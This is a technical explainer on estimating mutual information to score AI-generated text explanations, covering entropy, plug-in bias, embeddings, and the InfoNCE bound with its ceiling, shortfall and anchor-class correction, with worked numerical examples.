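# Estimating mutual information in text: InfoNCE, V-information and the evaluation of explanations

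## What mutual information measures in an explanation, and why text makes it hard

Mutual information (MI), a quantity from information theory, is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers have used it to score explanations, meaning texts that give reasons for an AI system's answer. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) proposes two such scores. The relevance score is the MI between the input and the explanation, and the informativeness score is the MI between the answer and the explanation.

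Both scores apply to any kind of explanation, in the same unit, without a human judge. But computing MI exactly requires the probability of every possible input, answer and explanation, and nobody knows these probabilities for text. Any reported score is therefore an estimate, and whoever reports it has chosen both which quantity to estimate and how to estimate it.

Zhu and Rudzicz used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each with a label and explanations. The label records whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, if the premise is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "The man is asleep", the label is contradiction, and an explanation might be "Nobody plays guitar while asleep". Below, X stands for the input (the sentence pair), Y for the answer or label, and E for the explanation.

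### Entropy, mutual information and a worked table

The entropy of a variable Y measures how uncertain Y is before anyone observes it. It is defined as H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where the sum runs over all values of Y. A variable with n equally likely values has entropy log n, and a variable with only one possible value has entropy 0. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, a label with three equally likely values has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

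The conditional entropy H(Y|E) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing E. MI is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from seeing E, I(Y;E) = H(Y) − H(Y|E). It is symmetric, so E provides as much information about Y as Y does about E, and it is zero only when Y and E are independent.

Suppose half the pairs in a collection are contradictions and half the explanations contain the word "not". The table gives the share of cases in each cell, with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) in brackets.

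| | Contradiction | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| "not" present | 0.40 (+0.47) | 0.10 (−0.92) |
| "not" absent | 0.10 (−0.92) | 0.40 (+0.47) |

PMI, defined as log p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. Independence would put 0.25 in every cell, so the top left cell gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 nats and the top right cell gets ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.92. MI is the average of these values over all cases, which is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. Subtracting the entropies gives the same result, since H(Y) is 0.69 and H(Y|E) is 0.50. Knowing whether the word is present removes a bit more than a quarter of the uncertainty about the label.

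A single case can correctly have a negative PMI, which means that the evidence in that case was misleading, as it was in a fifth of the cases in the table. MI is the average PMI and can't be negative, so a negative MI is always an estimation error.

### What processing does to information

Most of the argument that follows rests on two theorems. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on both. Under the data processing inequality, processing a variable cannot increase its MI with another variable. If E depends on Y only through X, then I(Y;E) cannot exceed I(Y;X) or I(X;E). Suppose a clerk copies the "not" entries from the table above and gets one in ten wrong. The MI between the label and the copy is only 0.12 nats, and no later processing of the copy alone can recover the lost information.

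The other theorem is that applying a reversible map leaves MI unchanged. For example, MI stays the same if we write 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", or if we translate every explanation into a cipher that someone with the key could undo.

That second example is a reason for caution in judging explanations by MI. An explanation in cipher has the same relevance and informativeness as the plain text, although no reader could use it. MI depends on what an observer with unlimited skill could infer, so it does not measure clarity, order or emphasis, which are much of what people want from an explanation.

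### Kinds of explanation, and three quantities

An extractive rationale consists of words selected from the input. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) describes a common way to build one. A network called the explainer assigns 0 or 1 to every word, the words assigned 1 form the rationale, and training pushes the explainer towards the selection with the largest MI with the label. By the data processing inequality, no selection can have higher MI with the label than the full input, so an unconstrained explainer could select every word. Designers therefore add penalties that keep the share of selected words near a preset level and favour unbroken stretches of text.

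A free-text explanation consists of new sentences written by a person or a model. It can mention facts that appear nowhere in the input, such as that sleeping people do not play instruments. A chain of thought is a sequence of reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer, so the answer may depend on it. Rationales and free-text explanations, by contrast, often come after the answer.

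For all of these, three quantities are candidates for a score.

| Quantity | Question | Largest value | A trivial way to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;E), relevance | How much about the input could one infer from the explanation? | H(X) | Copy the input |
| I(Y;E), informativeness | How far does the explanation alone settle the answer? | H(Y) | State the answer |
| I(Y;E given X), conditional MI | What does the explanation add about the answer for someone who has the input? | H(Y given X) | State the answer wherever the input leaves it open |

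The last column shows why none of these quantities should be read as a measure of quality. For example, I(Y;E) is as high as it can be when every explanation just states the correct label, as in "The label is contradiction."

Fano's inequality gives informativeness a firm practical meaning by relating it to error. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) proves a version for the internal states of a language model as it reasons, and the same bound applies to a reader who must guess the answer from an explanation. If there are three equally common labels and an explanation carries 0.1 nats about them, the reader's error rate p must satisfy p ln 2 + H(p) ≥ 1.10 − 0.10, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. The reader must therefore be wrong at least 45 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for blind guessing. So a score that looks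 negligible in nats can still allow a fair improvement in guessing, though it does not guarantee one.

It is not even clear that more relevance is better. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) measures the MI between a question and the chain of thought that follows, and finds that chains help more when this MI is low. It interprets this as evidence that a useful chain supplies information missing from the question. That fits the data, but a chain of irrelevant remarks would also have low MI with the question, so low relevance alone does not show that a chain is good.

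Conditional mutual information comes closest to what most people mean by an explanation that adds something. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) argues for this approach because existing metrics mostly measured how strongly a rationale is associated with a label, whereas an ideal metric should capture new information that neither the input nor the label supplies. However, defining that new information in Shannon's terms immediately raises a problem.

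### When the explanation comes from the input alone

Many explainers read the input, consult nothing else, and return the same text every time. E is then a fixed function of X. Anyone who knows X knows E, so H(E|X) = 0, and

I(X;E) = H(E) − H(E|X) = H(E).

The relevance of such explanations equals their entropy, so it depends only on how varied they are. If an explainer gives each of a million equally likely inputs its own serial number, its relevance is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats, the maximum. An explainer that writes a different and apt sentence for every input also scores 13.8 nats. One that chooses among three stock sentences can score at most ln 3 = 1.10 nats, however well it chooses.

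Researchers on neural networks had the same difficulty when they tried to track how much information about the input each layer retains. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the true MI is useless for this purpose in many standard networks without randomness. With n distinct, equally likely inputs, it stays at log n for almost any setting of the network's weights, and with continuous inputs it is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the infinite case from the general definition of MI, which is the largest value obtainable by dividing both variables into finitely many bins. When one variable is a continuous function of the other, finer bins always give a larger value. This infinite case does not arise for text, because there are only countably many sentences, but the problem of a constant value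 remains.

A language model that samples its words may explain one input in several ways. H(E|X) is then above zero, and relevance drops below H(E) because variation unrelated to the input no longer counts. The serial numbers would still have the highest relevance. In practice, most estimators would score them low, because the critic (the trained function that scores how well two items belong together) could not learn which number goes with which unseen input. This low score is welcome, but it comes from the critic's limits rather than from MI.

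The conditional quantity, I(Y;E|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,E), is a worse measure. If X determines E, the two terms are equal and the result is 0. The result is still 0 if E is sampled, because the sampler's randomness is independent of Y once X is known. It is also 0 if Y is the output of a deterministic model, because X then determines Y and leaves no uncertainty for any explanation to remove, even one from an expert.

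The value is therefore positive only if the input leaves the answer partly open and the explainer draws on another source of information about the answer. That source can be background knowledge, a retrieved document or the label itself. Zhu and Rudzicz scored free-text explanations that drew on the label. They gave ChatGPT the two sentences and the label, and asked it to continue the text after the word "because".

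When an explanation does come from the input alone, it cannot be more informative than it is relevant. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) derives this for deterministic transformations by splitting the information a transformation retains about the input into a part that bears on the label and a part that does not. If estimated informativeness exceeds estimated relevance, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

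Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had made the corresponding argument about BERT, a widely used language model. Many researchers had tried to measure how much information about grammar BERT's internal vectors contain. If different sentences always receive different vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors. The data processing inequality, applied in both directions, then shows that the sentence and its vectors contain exactly the same information about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that such studies should measure how easily the information can be extracted, though they knew of no settled definition of ease of extraction.

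Explanations can be useful even when I(Y;E|X) is 0. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that help show why. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms with no outside information, and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength from the rules and self-play. By Shannon's definition, neither gained any information, because the definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a theorem is already contained in the axioms. The paper instead defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power. V-information also restricts the observer, in its case to a chosen class of models. It measures how much a variable can reduce that class's prediction loss, and it can be positive when I(Y;E|X) is 0.

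Measures of reasoning chains already rely on this, often without much comment. *Think or Not?* (2025) computes the entropy of a language model's probabilities for the candidate answers after each step, and calls the drop from one step to the next the information gain. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) uses the average rise in the log-probability of the correct answer. If the model wrote the chain from the question alone, the true conditional MI is zero at every step. The gains in these studies are real, but only for a particular model that could not work out the answer in one go.

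### Why counting fails

Mutual information would be easy to estimate for the table of "not" and contradictions. We could collect a few thousand cases, count how many fall in each cell, and put the observed shares into the formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. It fails for sentences because almost every sentence occurs only once.

In a dataset of 10,000 input-explanation pairs where no input or explanation repeats, every input, explanation and pair has an observed frequency of 1/10,000. The plug-in estimate of I(X;E) is therefore ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats. Shuffling the explanations so that each is paired with a random input makes the true MI zero, but the estimate is still 9.2 because the counts are unchanged. The estimate of informativeness, I(Y;E), fails in the same way. Each explanation appears with only one label, so it seems to determine the label fully, and the estimate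 equals its maximum, H(Y). *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same effect in neural networks, where estimates from small bins equal the logarithm of the dataset size unless two inputs coincide.

The underlying problem is that entropy estimated from counts is too low, because rare outcomes are missing from the sample and the observed distribution looks more concentrated than the real one. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) notes that this error is substantial when samples are few. The Miller–Madow correction, a classical remedy, adds (m − 1)/(2N) to the estimate, where m is the number of possible outcomes and N is the number of samples. It works well for rolls of a die but not for sentences, where m is unknown and extremely large.

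Better estimation formulas help with words, which at least recur. In *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) reran an earlier study of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is associated with the adjectives used to describe them. Plug-in estimates put the MI at 20.5 percent of its possible maximum for Spanish, 20.0 for Italian and 45.3 for Arabic. The estimator that had done best in their tests gave 10.5, 11.4 and 34.8. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, so the original finding mostly held, though the association was much smaller. The highest plug-in values came from Arabic and Greek, the languages with the fewest samples, which may reflect bias from undersampling.

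Entropy is harder to estimate for whole sentences because they rarely repeat. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the distribution, the only information a sample gives about entropy is how many items occurred once, twice, three times and so on. If nothing repeats, the sample gives only a rough lower bound. For example, a sample of 10,000 sentences with no repeats would be unsurprising whether there were 100 million equally likely sentences or infinitely many. The entropy would be 18.4 nats in the first case and would have no upper limit in the second.

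The true values are probably large, too. If an explanation picks out its input from a million equally likely candidates, the two share 13.8 nats. If it narrows the candidates to ten, they still share 11.5. The sentence about guitars and sleep fits few other pairs in a collection, and there are far more than a million possible sentence pairs. Informativeness about three labels cannot exceed 1.10 nats. An estimator for relevance must therefore handle tens of nats or more, while an estimator for informativeness may have to resolve hundredths of a nat, and few methods do both well.

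### Embeddings

To avoid counting, estimators use the similarities between texts. An embedding model turns each text into a fixed-length vector, placing related texts close together, and the estimator works on the vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz treat this step as a requirement. They used three embedding models, two with vectors of 1,024 numbers and one with 1,536, and found that the choice of model changes the scores.

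In theory, embedding a text can lose information but never add it, and it need not lose any. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard text-generating transformers almost surely give two different texts different final vectors. Because the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, in a strong mathematical sense, two texts can share a vector only within a set of weight settings so small that random initialisation almost surely misses it. Training never moves the weights into that set. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two texts with the same vector. Rounding the numbers to low precision can break the guarantee, and the theorem does not cover encoder models such as RoBERTa, one of the three models in the e-SNLI work.

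Information that is present in a vector in this sense may be very hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a text quickly from the vectors at all its positions. Recovering it from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. An MI estimator gets one vector per text and also lacks an efficient way to recover the text from it.

Training makes the vectors capture some aspects of a text better than others. Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* that the training objectives of several well-known models, including BERT, amount to maximising a lower bound on the MI between parts of a sentence, such as a hidden word and the words around it. The vectors may retain little about details that rarely help with such predictions.

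Numbers seem to be an example of this. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a thousand financial questions, such as who owns over 15 percent of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the figure (a 20 percent stake or a 5 percent stake), and the researchers varied how the numbers were written. A model was correct if it placed the question's vector closer to the right answer's vector than to the wrong one's. Average accuracy was 0.54, where chance is 0.5. Models built on large language models did a little better (0.56) than older encoders (0.51), and nearly all the models failed on four-digit integers.

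Negation is another problem, and a worrying one for a task in which "not" can turn entailment into contradiction. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares how far a sentence's vector moves when the sentence is negated and when it is slightly garbled. In a good model, negation should move the vector farther. This holds for some models, but the older FastText vectors place the negated sentence closer to the original than they place the garbled one, and for several models the two kinds of change are almost indistinguishable. They are even harder to distinguish in longer sentences.

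These tests compare vectors only by distance, and a more flexible model might still recover the number or the negation from them. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) makes the same reservation about its linear probes, which are simple models that predict properties of a sentence from its vector. The information they recover is a minimum, and the vector may contain more. An explanation's score therefore depends on the text, the embedding and the model that reads the embedding, and any of the three may be responsible for a low score.

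The length of the vectors is a poor guide to how much information they share. Zhu and Rudzicz found their estimates surprisingly small compared with the capacity of the channel. Two vectors of 1,024 binary entries could share up to 1,024 × ln 2, or about 710 nats (the paper prints 618). Zhu and Rudzicz suggest that strong correlations among the entries reduce this capacity. But capacity is a poor basis for comparison in any case, because copying each number in a vector 50 times makes the vector 50 times as long without adding any information.

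Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that the difficulty of estimating MI depends on how many independent hidden quantities lie behind the dependence. They varied this number in pairs of 500-dimensional vectors with a true MI of 4 bits (2.8 nats). With 10 hidden quantities, a few hundred samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100, even about 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information, and with 500 the estimates stayed far below the true value. Spreading the same MI over more quantities made each one harder to detect, because the correlation per quantity fell from about 0.65 to 0.23 and then 0.11. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, likewise obtained good approximations for variables with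 over a thousand dimensions, provided that the dependence between them had few dimensions.

If explanations share little with their inputs beyond a topic and a relation, a few thousand examples may be enough to estimate the mutual information. Explanations that repeat who did what, where and with which object share many separate things with their inputs, and may need far more data than most explanation datasets contain. Nobody can tell from a vector which case applies to a set of explanations.

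### Bias, variance and bounds

Arora and colleagues give the standard definitions of bias and variance, the two sources of error in an estimator. Bias is the difference between the average result, over many samples of the same size, and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so either one can make an estimator inaccurate.

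Repeating a measurement reveals an estimator's variance but not its bias. Suppose the true relevance of some explanations is 12 nats, and ten runs with different random seeds all return values between 5.9 and 6.1. The error bar will be tiny, but the estimate will be about half the true value. An estimator that returned 6 whatever the data would have no variance. Abdelaleem and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem for MI in general. One reason they give is that reversibly re-coding a continuous variable leaves its true MI unchanged, but no estimator can be unaffected by every such re-coding. Whether the data suit an estimator therefore depends partly on how they are encoded.

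Some estimators are lower or upper bounds on the true MI, so the direction of their error is known. The entropy of the labels is a simple upper bound on informativeness, so any estimate above 1.10 nats for three labels is wrong. For a lower bound, one can train a model to predict the label from the explanation. Pimentel and colleagues show that the model's average loss, measured as the negative log-probability of the true label, is at least H(Y|E), so H(Y) minus that loss is at most I(Y;E). A better model gives a tighter bound. The guarantee holds only for the average over the whole population. A model that has memorised its training cases can have a loss below H(Y|E) on them, which can make the estimate exceed I(Y;E).

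Lower bounds are unreliable for comparisons. If one set of explanations carries at least 3 nats and another at least 4, either may carry more. By the data processing inequality, for example, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a simple vector that ignores the sentence around the word. Yet when Pimentel and colleagues estimated both in eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The models that read BERT's vectors had learned less well from limited data, so their bound was looser and the ranking was reversed.

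## InfoNCE: how it works, where it saturates and how it can be corrected

InfoNCE (information noise-contrastive estimation) estimates MI with a matching test. A critic scores an input against K explanations, one of which belongs to that input. The higher the probability the critic gives to the correct explanation, the higher the estimate. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced the method in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) to train networks on speech, images and text without labels, and noted that it also gives a lower bound on MI.

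Zhu and Rudzicz use InfoNCE only for relevance. They don't need it for informativeness, because a label has few possible values and a classifier can score them all. Kong and colleagues point out that InfoNCE is analogous to the ordinary classification loss when the candidates include every possible value and all values are equally common. Nobody can list every possible explanation, so InfoNCE uses a sample of K instead.

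### The procedure

1. Collect pairs of an input and its explanation, and set some of them aside as held-out pairs.
2. Turn every text into a vector with an embedding model.
3. Draw a batch of K training pairs and compute the critic's score for all K × K combinations of an input with an explanation. Zhu and Rudzicz use the score exp(xᵀWe), where x and e are the two vectors and W is a matrix of trainable weights.
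4. For each input, divide the true partner's score by the sum of the scores of all K explanations. This gives the probability that the critic assigns to the true partner. The cross-entropy is the average of −ln of these probabilities.
5. Adjust the critic to lower the cross-entropy, and repeat with new batches.
6. Freeze the critic, compute the average cross-entropy on batches of held-out pairs, and subtract it from ln K.

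The table shows the probabilities for a held-out batch of four. The true partners are on the diagonal.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 | Explanation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Input 2 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Input 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.03 |
| Input 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.60** |

The values of −ln for the diagonal are 0.36, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.51, so the cross-entropy, which is their mean, is 0.42. Since ln 4 is 1.39, the estimate is 0.97 nats. The estimate would be 0 if the critic gave every explanation a probability of 0.25, and 1.39 if it always gave the correct explanation a probability of 1. It is negative when the critic does worse than chance on the held-out pairs.

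The test can also be reversed, so that the choice is among K inputs for a given explanation. Both versions give lower bounds, but their estimates can differ. Zhu and Rudzicz describe a choice among explanations, but their formula sums over inputs. Their cross-entropy formula also lacks its minus sign, so code that followed it literally would return values above ln K.

### Why the result is a lower bound

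The PMI is the logarithm of the density ratio r(x,e) = p(x,e)/(p(x)p(e)). Suppose an input comes with K explanations, one its true partner and the rest drawn at random from all explanations. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given explanation is the partner is its density ratio divided by the sum of all K ratios. If the ratios are 8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first explanation is the partner with probability 8/9. The best possible critic therefore scores each explanation in proportion to its density ratio, which is why a matching test contains information about MI.

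Van den Oord and colleagues derived a bound from this by replacing the sum over the wrong candidates with its expected value, which is an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without this approximation, in two steps.

The first step is an inequality that holds for any positive function g:

I(X;E) ≥ (average of ln g over true pairs) + 1 − (average of g over random pairs).

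The bound follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1. If we set t = g/r and average over true pairs, the left side becomes the average of ln g minus the MI. The right side becomes the average of g over random pairs, minus 1, because dividing by r converts an average over true pairs into one over random pairs.

In the second step, g may also depend on K − 1 extra explanations drawn at random. These are independent of the pair, so they leave the MI unchanged and the inequality still holds. Let g be the critic's score for the explanation in the pair, divided by the average score of all K explanations. For a random pair, all K explanations are equally unrelated to the input, so the expected value of g is the same whichever explanation is in the numerator. The K possible values of g always add up to K, so this expected value is 1. The last two terms of the inequality therefore cancel, leaving the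 average of ln g. Since g is K times the probability assigned to the true partner, this average is ln K minus the cross-entropy, which is the InfoNCE estimate.

The proof holds for any critic, good or bad, that does not depend on the evaluation pairs. This is why those pairs are held out. If the critic had memorised them, the estimate would be ln K even if the true MI were zero. The bound applies to the expected value, so the estimate from a single batch can still exceed the true MI by chance. Poole and colleagues studied the case of unlimited data, where overfitting does not arise, so their experiments provide little evidence about how InfoNCE behaves with a few thousand explanations.

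### The ceiling, and the loss below it

No probability exceeds 1, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K. The limit also follows from the test itself. The position of the true partner among K candidates has an entropy of ln K, so a text can provide at most ln K nats of information about it.

The ceiling rises slowly, since each doubling of the number of candidates, K, adds only 0.69 nats. It is 4.16 nats for 64 candidates and 6.93 for 1,024. An explanation that picks out its input from a million carries 13.8 nats, and InfoNCE would need at least a million candidates to return that value. The ceiling may be one reason the relevance scores in the e-SNLI study are so low.

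Poole and colleagues showed this saturation on pairs of 20-dimensional vectors with a known correlation. As they raised the correlation, the InfoNCE estimate levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size, and its variance stayed low. With the best possible critic and a small batch, the error grew in proportion to the true MI.

InfoNCE also falls short when the true MI is below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, offer a formula for the shortfall. They work in bits. For a true MI of D bits, they state that the estimate can be at most

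D − log₂((2^D − 1)/K + 1).

With a true value of 2 bits, this formula would limit the estimate to 1.19 bits at K = 4 and 1.93 bits at K = 64. But the formula is not a valid upper limit. Its proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction when relating the logarithm of an average to the average of a logarithm.

It fails in a small case where K is 2 and there are two equally likely inputs, each with its own explanation, so the MI is 1 bit. Half the time, the randomly drawn second explanation is the same as the first, so a perfect critic can only guess and scores 0. The other half of the time, it scores 1 bit. The expected estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, which is above the formula's maximum of 0.415.

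When a collection has M equally likely inputs, each with its own explanation, the formula gives a lower bound for a perfect critic. The exact values are only slightly higher.

| True MI (bits) | K | Ceiling (bits) | Formula (bits) | Expected estimate with a perfect critic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 64 | 6 | 5.91 | 5.94 |
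| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 9.00 | 9.17 |

So the main conclusion of Ryu and colleagues still holds that at any finite K, even with a perfect critic, the InfoNCE estimate is on average below the true MI, unless the MI is zero. This happens because some wrong candidates fit the input by chance. Let Z be the average density ratio of K randomly drawn explanations. Z has an expected value of 1 but varies from batch to batch. The shortfall is exactly the expected value of Z ln Z, which is positive whenever Z varies.

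For large K, the shortfall is about χ²/(2K) nats, where χ² is the density ratio averaged over true pairs, minus 1. If the true MI is I nats, χ² is at least e^I − 1. So when the true MI is 5 nats, keeping the shortfall to 0.1 nats takes at least about 740 candidates, although 149 are enough to raise the ceiling above 5 nats.

The loss can be much larger if a few explanations carry most of the information, because the ceiling applies to each pair separately. Suppose one explanation in ten identifies its input among 163,000 equally likely ones, and the rest are a single stock phrase. The specific explanations have a PMI of 12 nats and the stock phrase has a PMI of 0, so the MI is 1.2 nats. With K = 64 candidate inputs per explanation, a perfect critic scores ln 64 = 4.16 nats on the specific explanations and 0 on the others. The estimate is then 0.42 nats, which is about a third of the true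 value and far below the ceiling. An estimate far below ln K therefore doesn't show that K was large enough.

Poole and colleagues proposed raising the ceiling by replacing the average score in the denominator with a mixture, in which a share α comes from the batch and the rest from a separately trained estimate of what the average should be. A correction term keeps the result a lower bound. The ceiling becomes ln(K/α), which is 8.76 nats for K = 64 and α = 0.01. That setting gave the best estimates in their harder test, in which they mixed and cubed the entries of one of the vectors. But a smaller α increases the variance, and none of the estimators they tried was both accurate and low in variance when the MI was high. Ryu and colleagues point out that a version of this estimator without the correction term is no longer a lower bound.

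### Why scores for single pairs are unsafe

Anyone who evaluates explanations will want a score for each one, such as its PMI, as well as the average. The PMI is the logarithm of the density ratio, but even a perfect critic's raw score may not give it, because the matching test determines the ratio only up to an unknown factor.

Suppose the true ratios for some input are 8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic returns 80, 5, 3 and 2. Both sets give the same probabilities when normalized, and therefore the same cross-entropy, so training does not correct the scores. The scores are ten times too large here, but may be a hundred times too large for the next input. The logarithm of the raw score therefore equals the PMI plus an unknown amount that depends on the input.

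If each input is scored against several candidate explanations, the unknown amount is the same for every explanation of that input, so their raw scores can be compared with each other but not with the scores of explanations of other inputs. If each explanation is instead scored against several candidate inputs, the unknown amount depends on the explanation, so raw scores can't be used to compare even two explanations of the same input.

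Zhu and Rudzicz avoid this problem. Their score for a pair is ln K plus the log-probability of the true partner within its batch. Dividing by the sum of the scores cancels the factor. In the batch of four, the pairs score 1.03, 0.69, 1.28 and 0.88. Two other problems remain.

One problem is that a pair's score depends on which other texts happened to be in the batch. Suppose the scores for input 1 had been 7 for the true partner and 1 for each of the other three explanations, which also gives a probability of 0.7. Replacing one of the others with a close paraphrase of the true partner that also scores 7 lowers the probability to 7/16 and the pair's score from 1.03 to 0.56, although the explanation is unchanged. The same happens if a near-duplicate of the input brings a similar explanation into the batch. Averaging each pair's score over many random batches removes most of this noise.

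The other problem, which averaging does not fix, is that the score compresses high PMI values. With a perfect critic and 64 candidates, a PMI of 5 nats gives a score of roughly 3.8 and a PMI of 12 gives 4.16, so a difference of 7 nats shrinks to less than 0.4. Low values are almost unchanged, so a PMI of −3 still gives about −3. Such scores can rank explanations roughly, but small differences between high scores may reflect large differences in information or just noise.

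### How an anchor class fixes the factor

Ryu and colleagues remove the unknown factor by adding one more possible answer to the test, "none of these". They call it the anchor class, and the method InfoNCE-anchor. Some questions now contain K random candidates and no true partner. Each of the K positions has a prior weight of 1, and the anchor has a weight of ν, usually set to 1. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

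- candidate i is the partner: r_i/(ν + r_1 + … + r_K)
- none of them is the partner: ν/(ν + r_1 + … + r_K)

In the example with ratios of 8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct probability of "none of these" is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. A critic that returned scores of 80, 5, 3 and 2 would give 1/91, or about 1 percent. This greatly overestimates the chance that a partner is present, so the loss would rise on the questions without one. Multiplying all the scores by a constant now changes the loss, because ν stays fixed, and the loss is lowest when the scores equal the true density ratios.

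The change requires little extra computation, because a batch of B pairs already provides two questions per item, each with K = B − 1 candidates. One question contains the true partner and all but one of the other candidates, and the second contains all B − 1 others without the partner. Both use scores that InfoNCE already computes for the batch. Following the definition of MI as average PMI, the final estimate is the average logarithm of the critic's score over held-out true pairs, rather than ln K minus a loss.

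This estimate is not capped at ln K, and on text with known MI it was more accurate than InfoNCE. However, it is no longer a lower bound. If the critic's scores were twice the true ratios, the estimate would be 0.69 nats too high, and there would be no way to detect the error from the result.

The evidence for very high values is also weak. With 64 candidates, raising a true partner's score from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the loss on that question by less than 0.006 nats, so training has little effect on whether the critic outputs 9.2 nats or 11.5. Removing the cap allows high estimates, but the data must still contain enough evidence to support them.

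Ryu and colleagues tested single-pair scores by using them to predict whether two proteins interact. Each score was an estimate of the pair's PMI, computed from the vectors of a language model trained on protein sequences. They measured success by the chance that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one. InfoNCE-anchor reached 0.97 for ligands and their receptors, and 0.80 for kinases (a type of enzyme) and their targets. The special case with K = 1, in which the critic only classifies a single pair as real or random, reached 0.95 and 0.77. For kinases, the difference is well within the spread over 20 runs. Ryu and colleagues left out ordinary InfoNCE, arguing that its unknown factor makes it unsuitable for this task, so the experiment does not measure how much harm the factor does in practice.

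In another experiment, Ryu and colleagues trained image networks with each method and tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting features. Accuracy was 65.98 percent with InfoNCE and 65.74 percent with the anchor, which suggests that the anchor may sometimes make little difference. They conclude that the factor is either nearly constant or irrelevant for learning features. In either case, raw InfoNCE scores are still unsafe for evaluating explanations, because one cannot tell from the loss whether the factor is constant.

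### Critic and batch size

Zhu and Rudzicz use a log-bilinear critic, in which the logarithm of the score is a weighted sum of products, each of one entry of x and one entry of e. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, it has about a million weights. A separable critic, which is more flexible, passes each text through its own network and multiplies the two outputs. A joint critic feeds both texts together into one network, so it can compare them in detail, for example by checking whether both mention the same number.

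A separable critic needs 2K passes through a network for each batch, while a joint critic needs K². At K = 1,024, that is 2,048 passes compared with about a million. Poole and colleagues found that joint critics did better with some other estimators, but that the choice of critic mattered less for InfoNCE. However, their data were numerical vectors with a simple dependence, and a relation such as contradiction between sentences may be harder for a critic to capture.

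A common critic design can cap the estimate well below ln K. Many critics divide the cosine similarity of two vectors by a number called the temperature, then take the exponential. Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, at a temperature of 1 and with 64 candidates the true partner's probability cannot exceed 10.5 percent, even if its similarity is 1 and every other candidate's is −1. The estimate then stays below 1.91 nats, although ln K is 4.16. Making the temperature trainable avoids this.

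If a language model wrote the explanations and its probabilities are available, no trained critic is needed. Poole and colleagues show that the conditional probability p(e|x) is an optimal critic when InfoNCE compares different inputs for a fixed explanation. When it compares different explanations for a fixed input, p(e|x) must also be divided by p(e), because otherwise explanations that are common across all inputs score too high. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formula that compares explanations for a fixed input but names log p(y|x) as the optimal critic, which is right only if all the compared texts are equally common. With that critic, the formula still gives a lower bound, but a looser one than necessary.

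Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization*, identify the dependence on large, computationally demanding batches as a main weakness of InfoNCE. Reaching a ceiling of 12 nats takes 163,000 candidates, and scoring every combination in a single batch would mean computing more than 26 billion scores.

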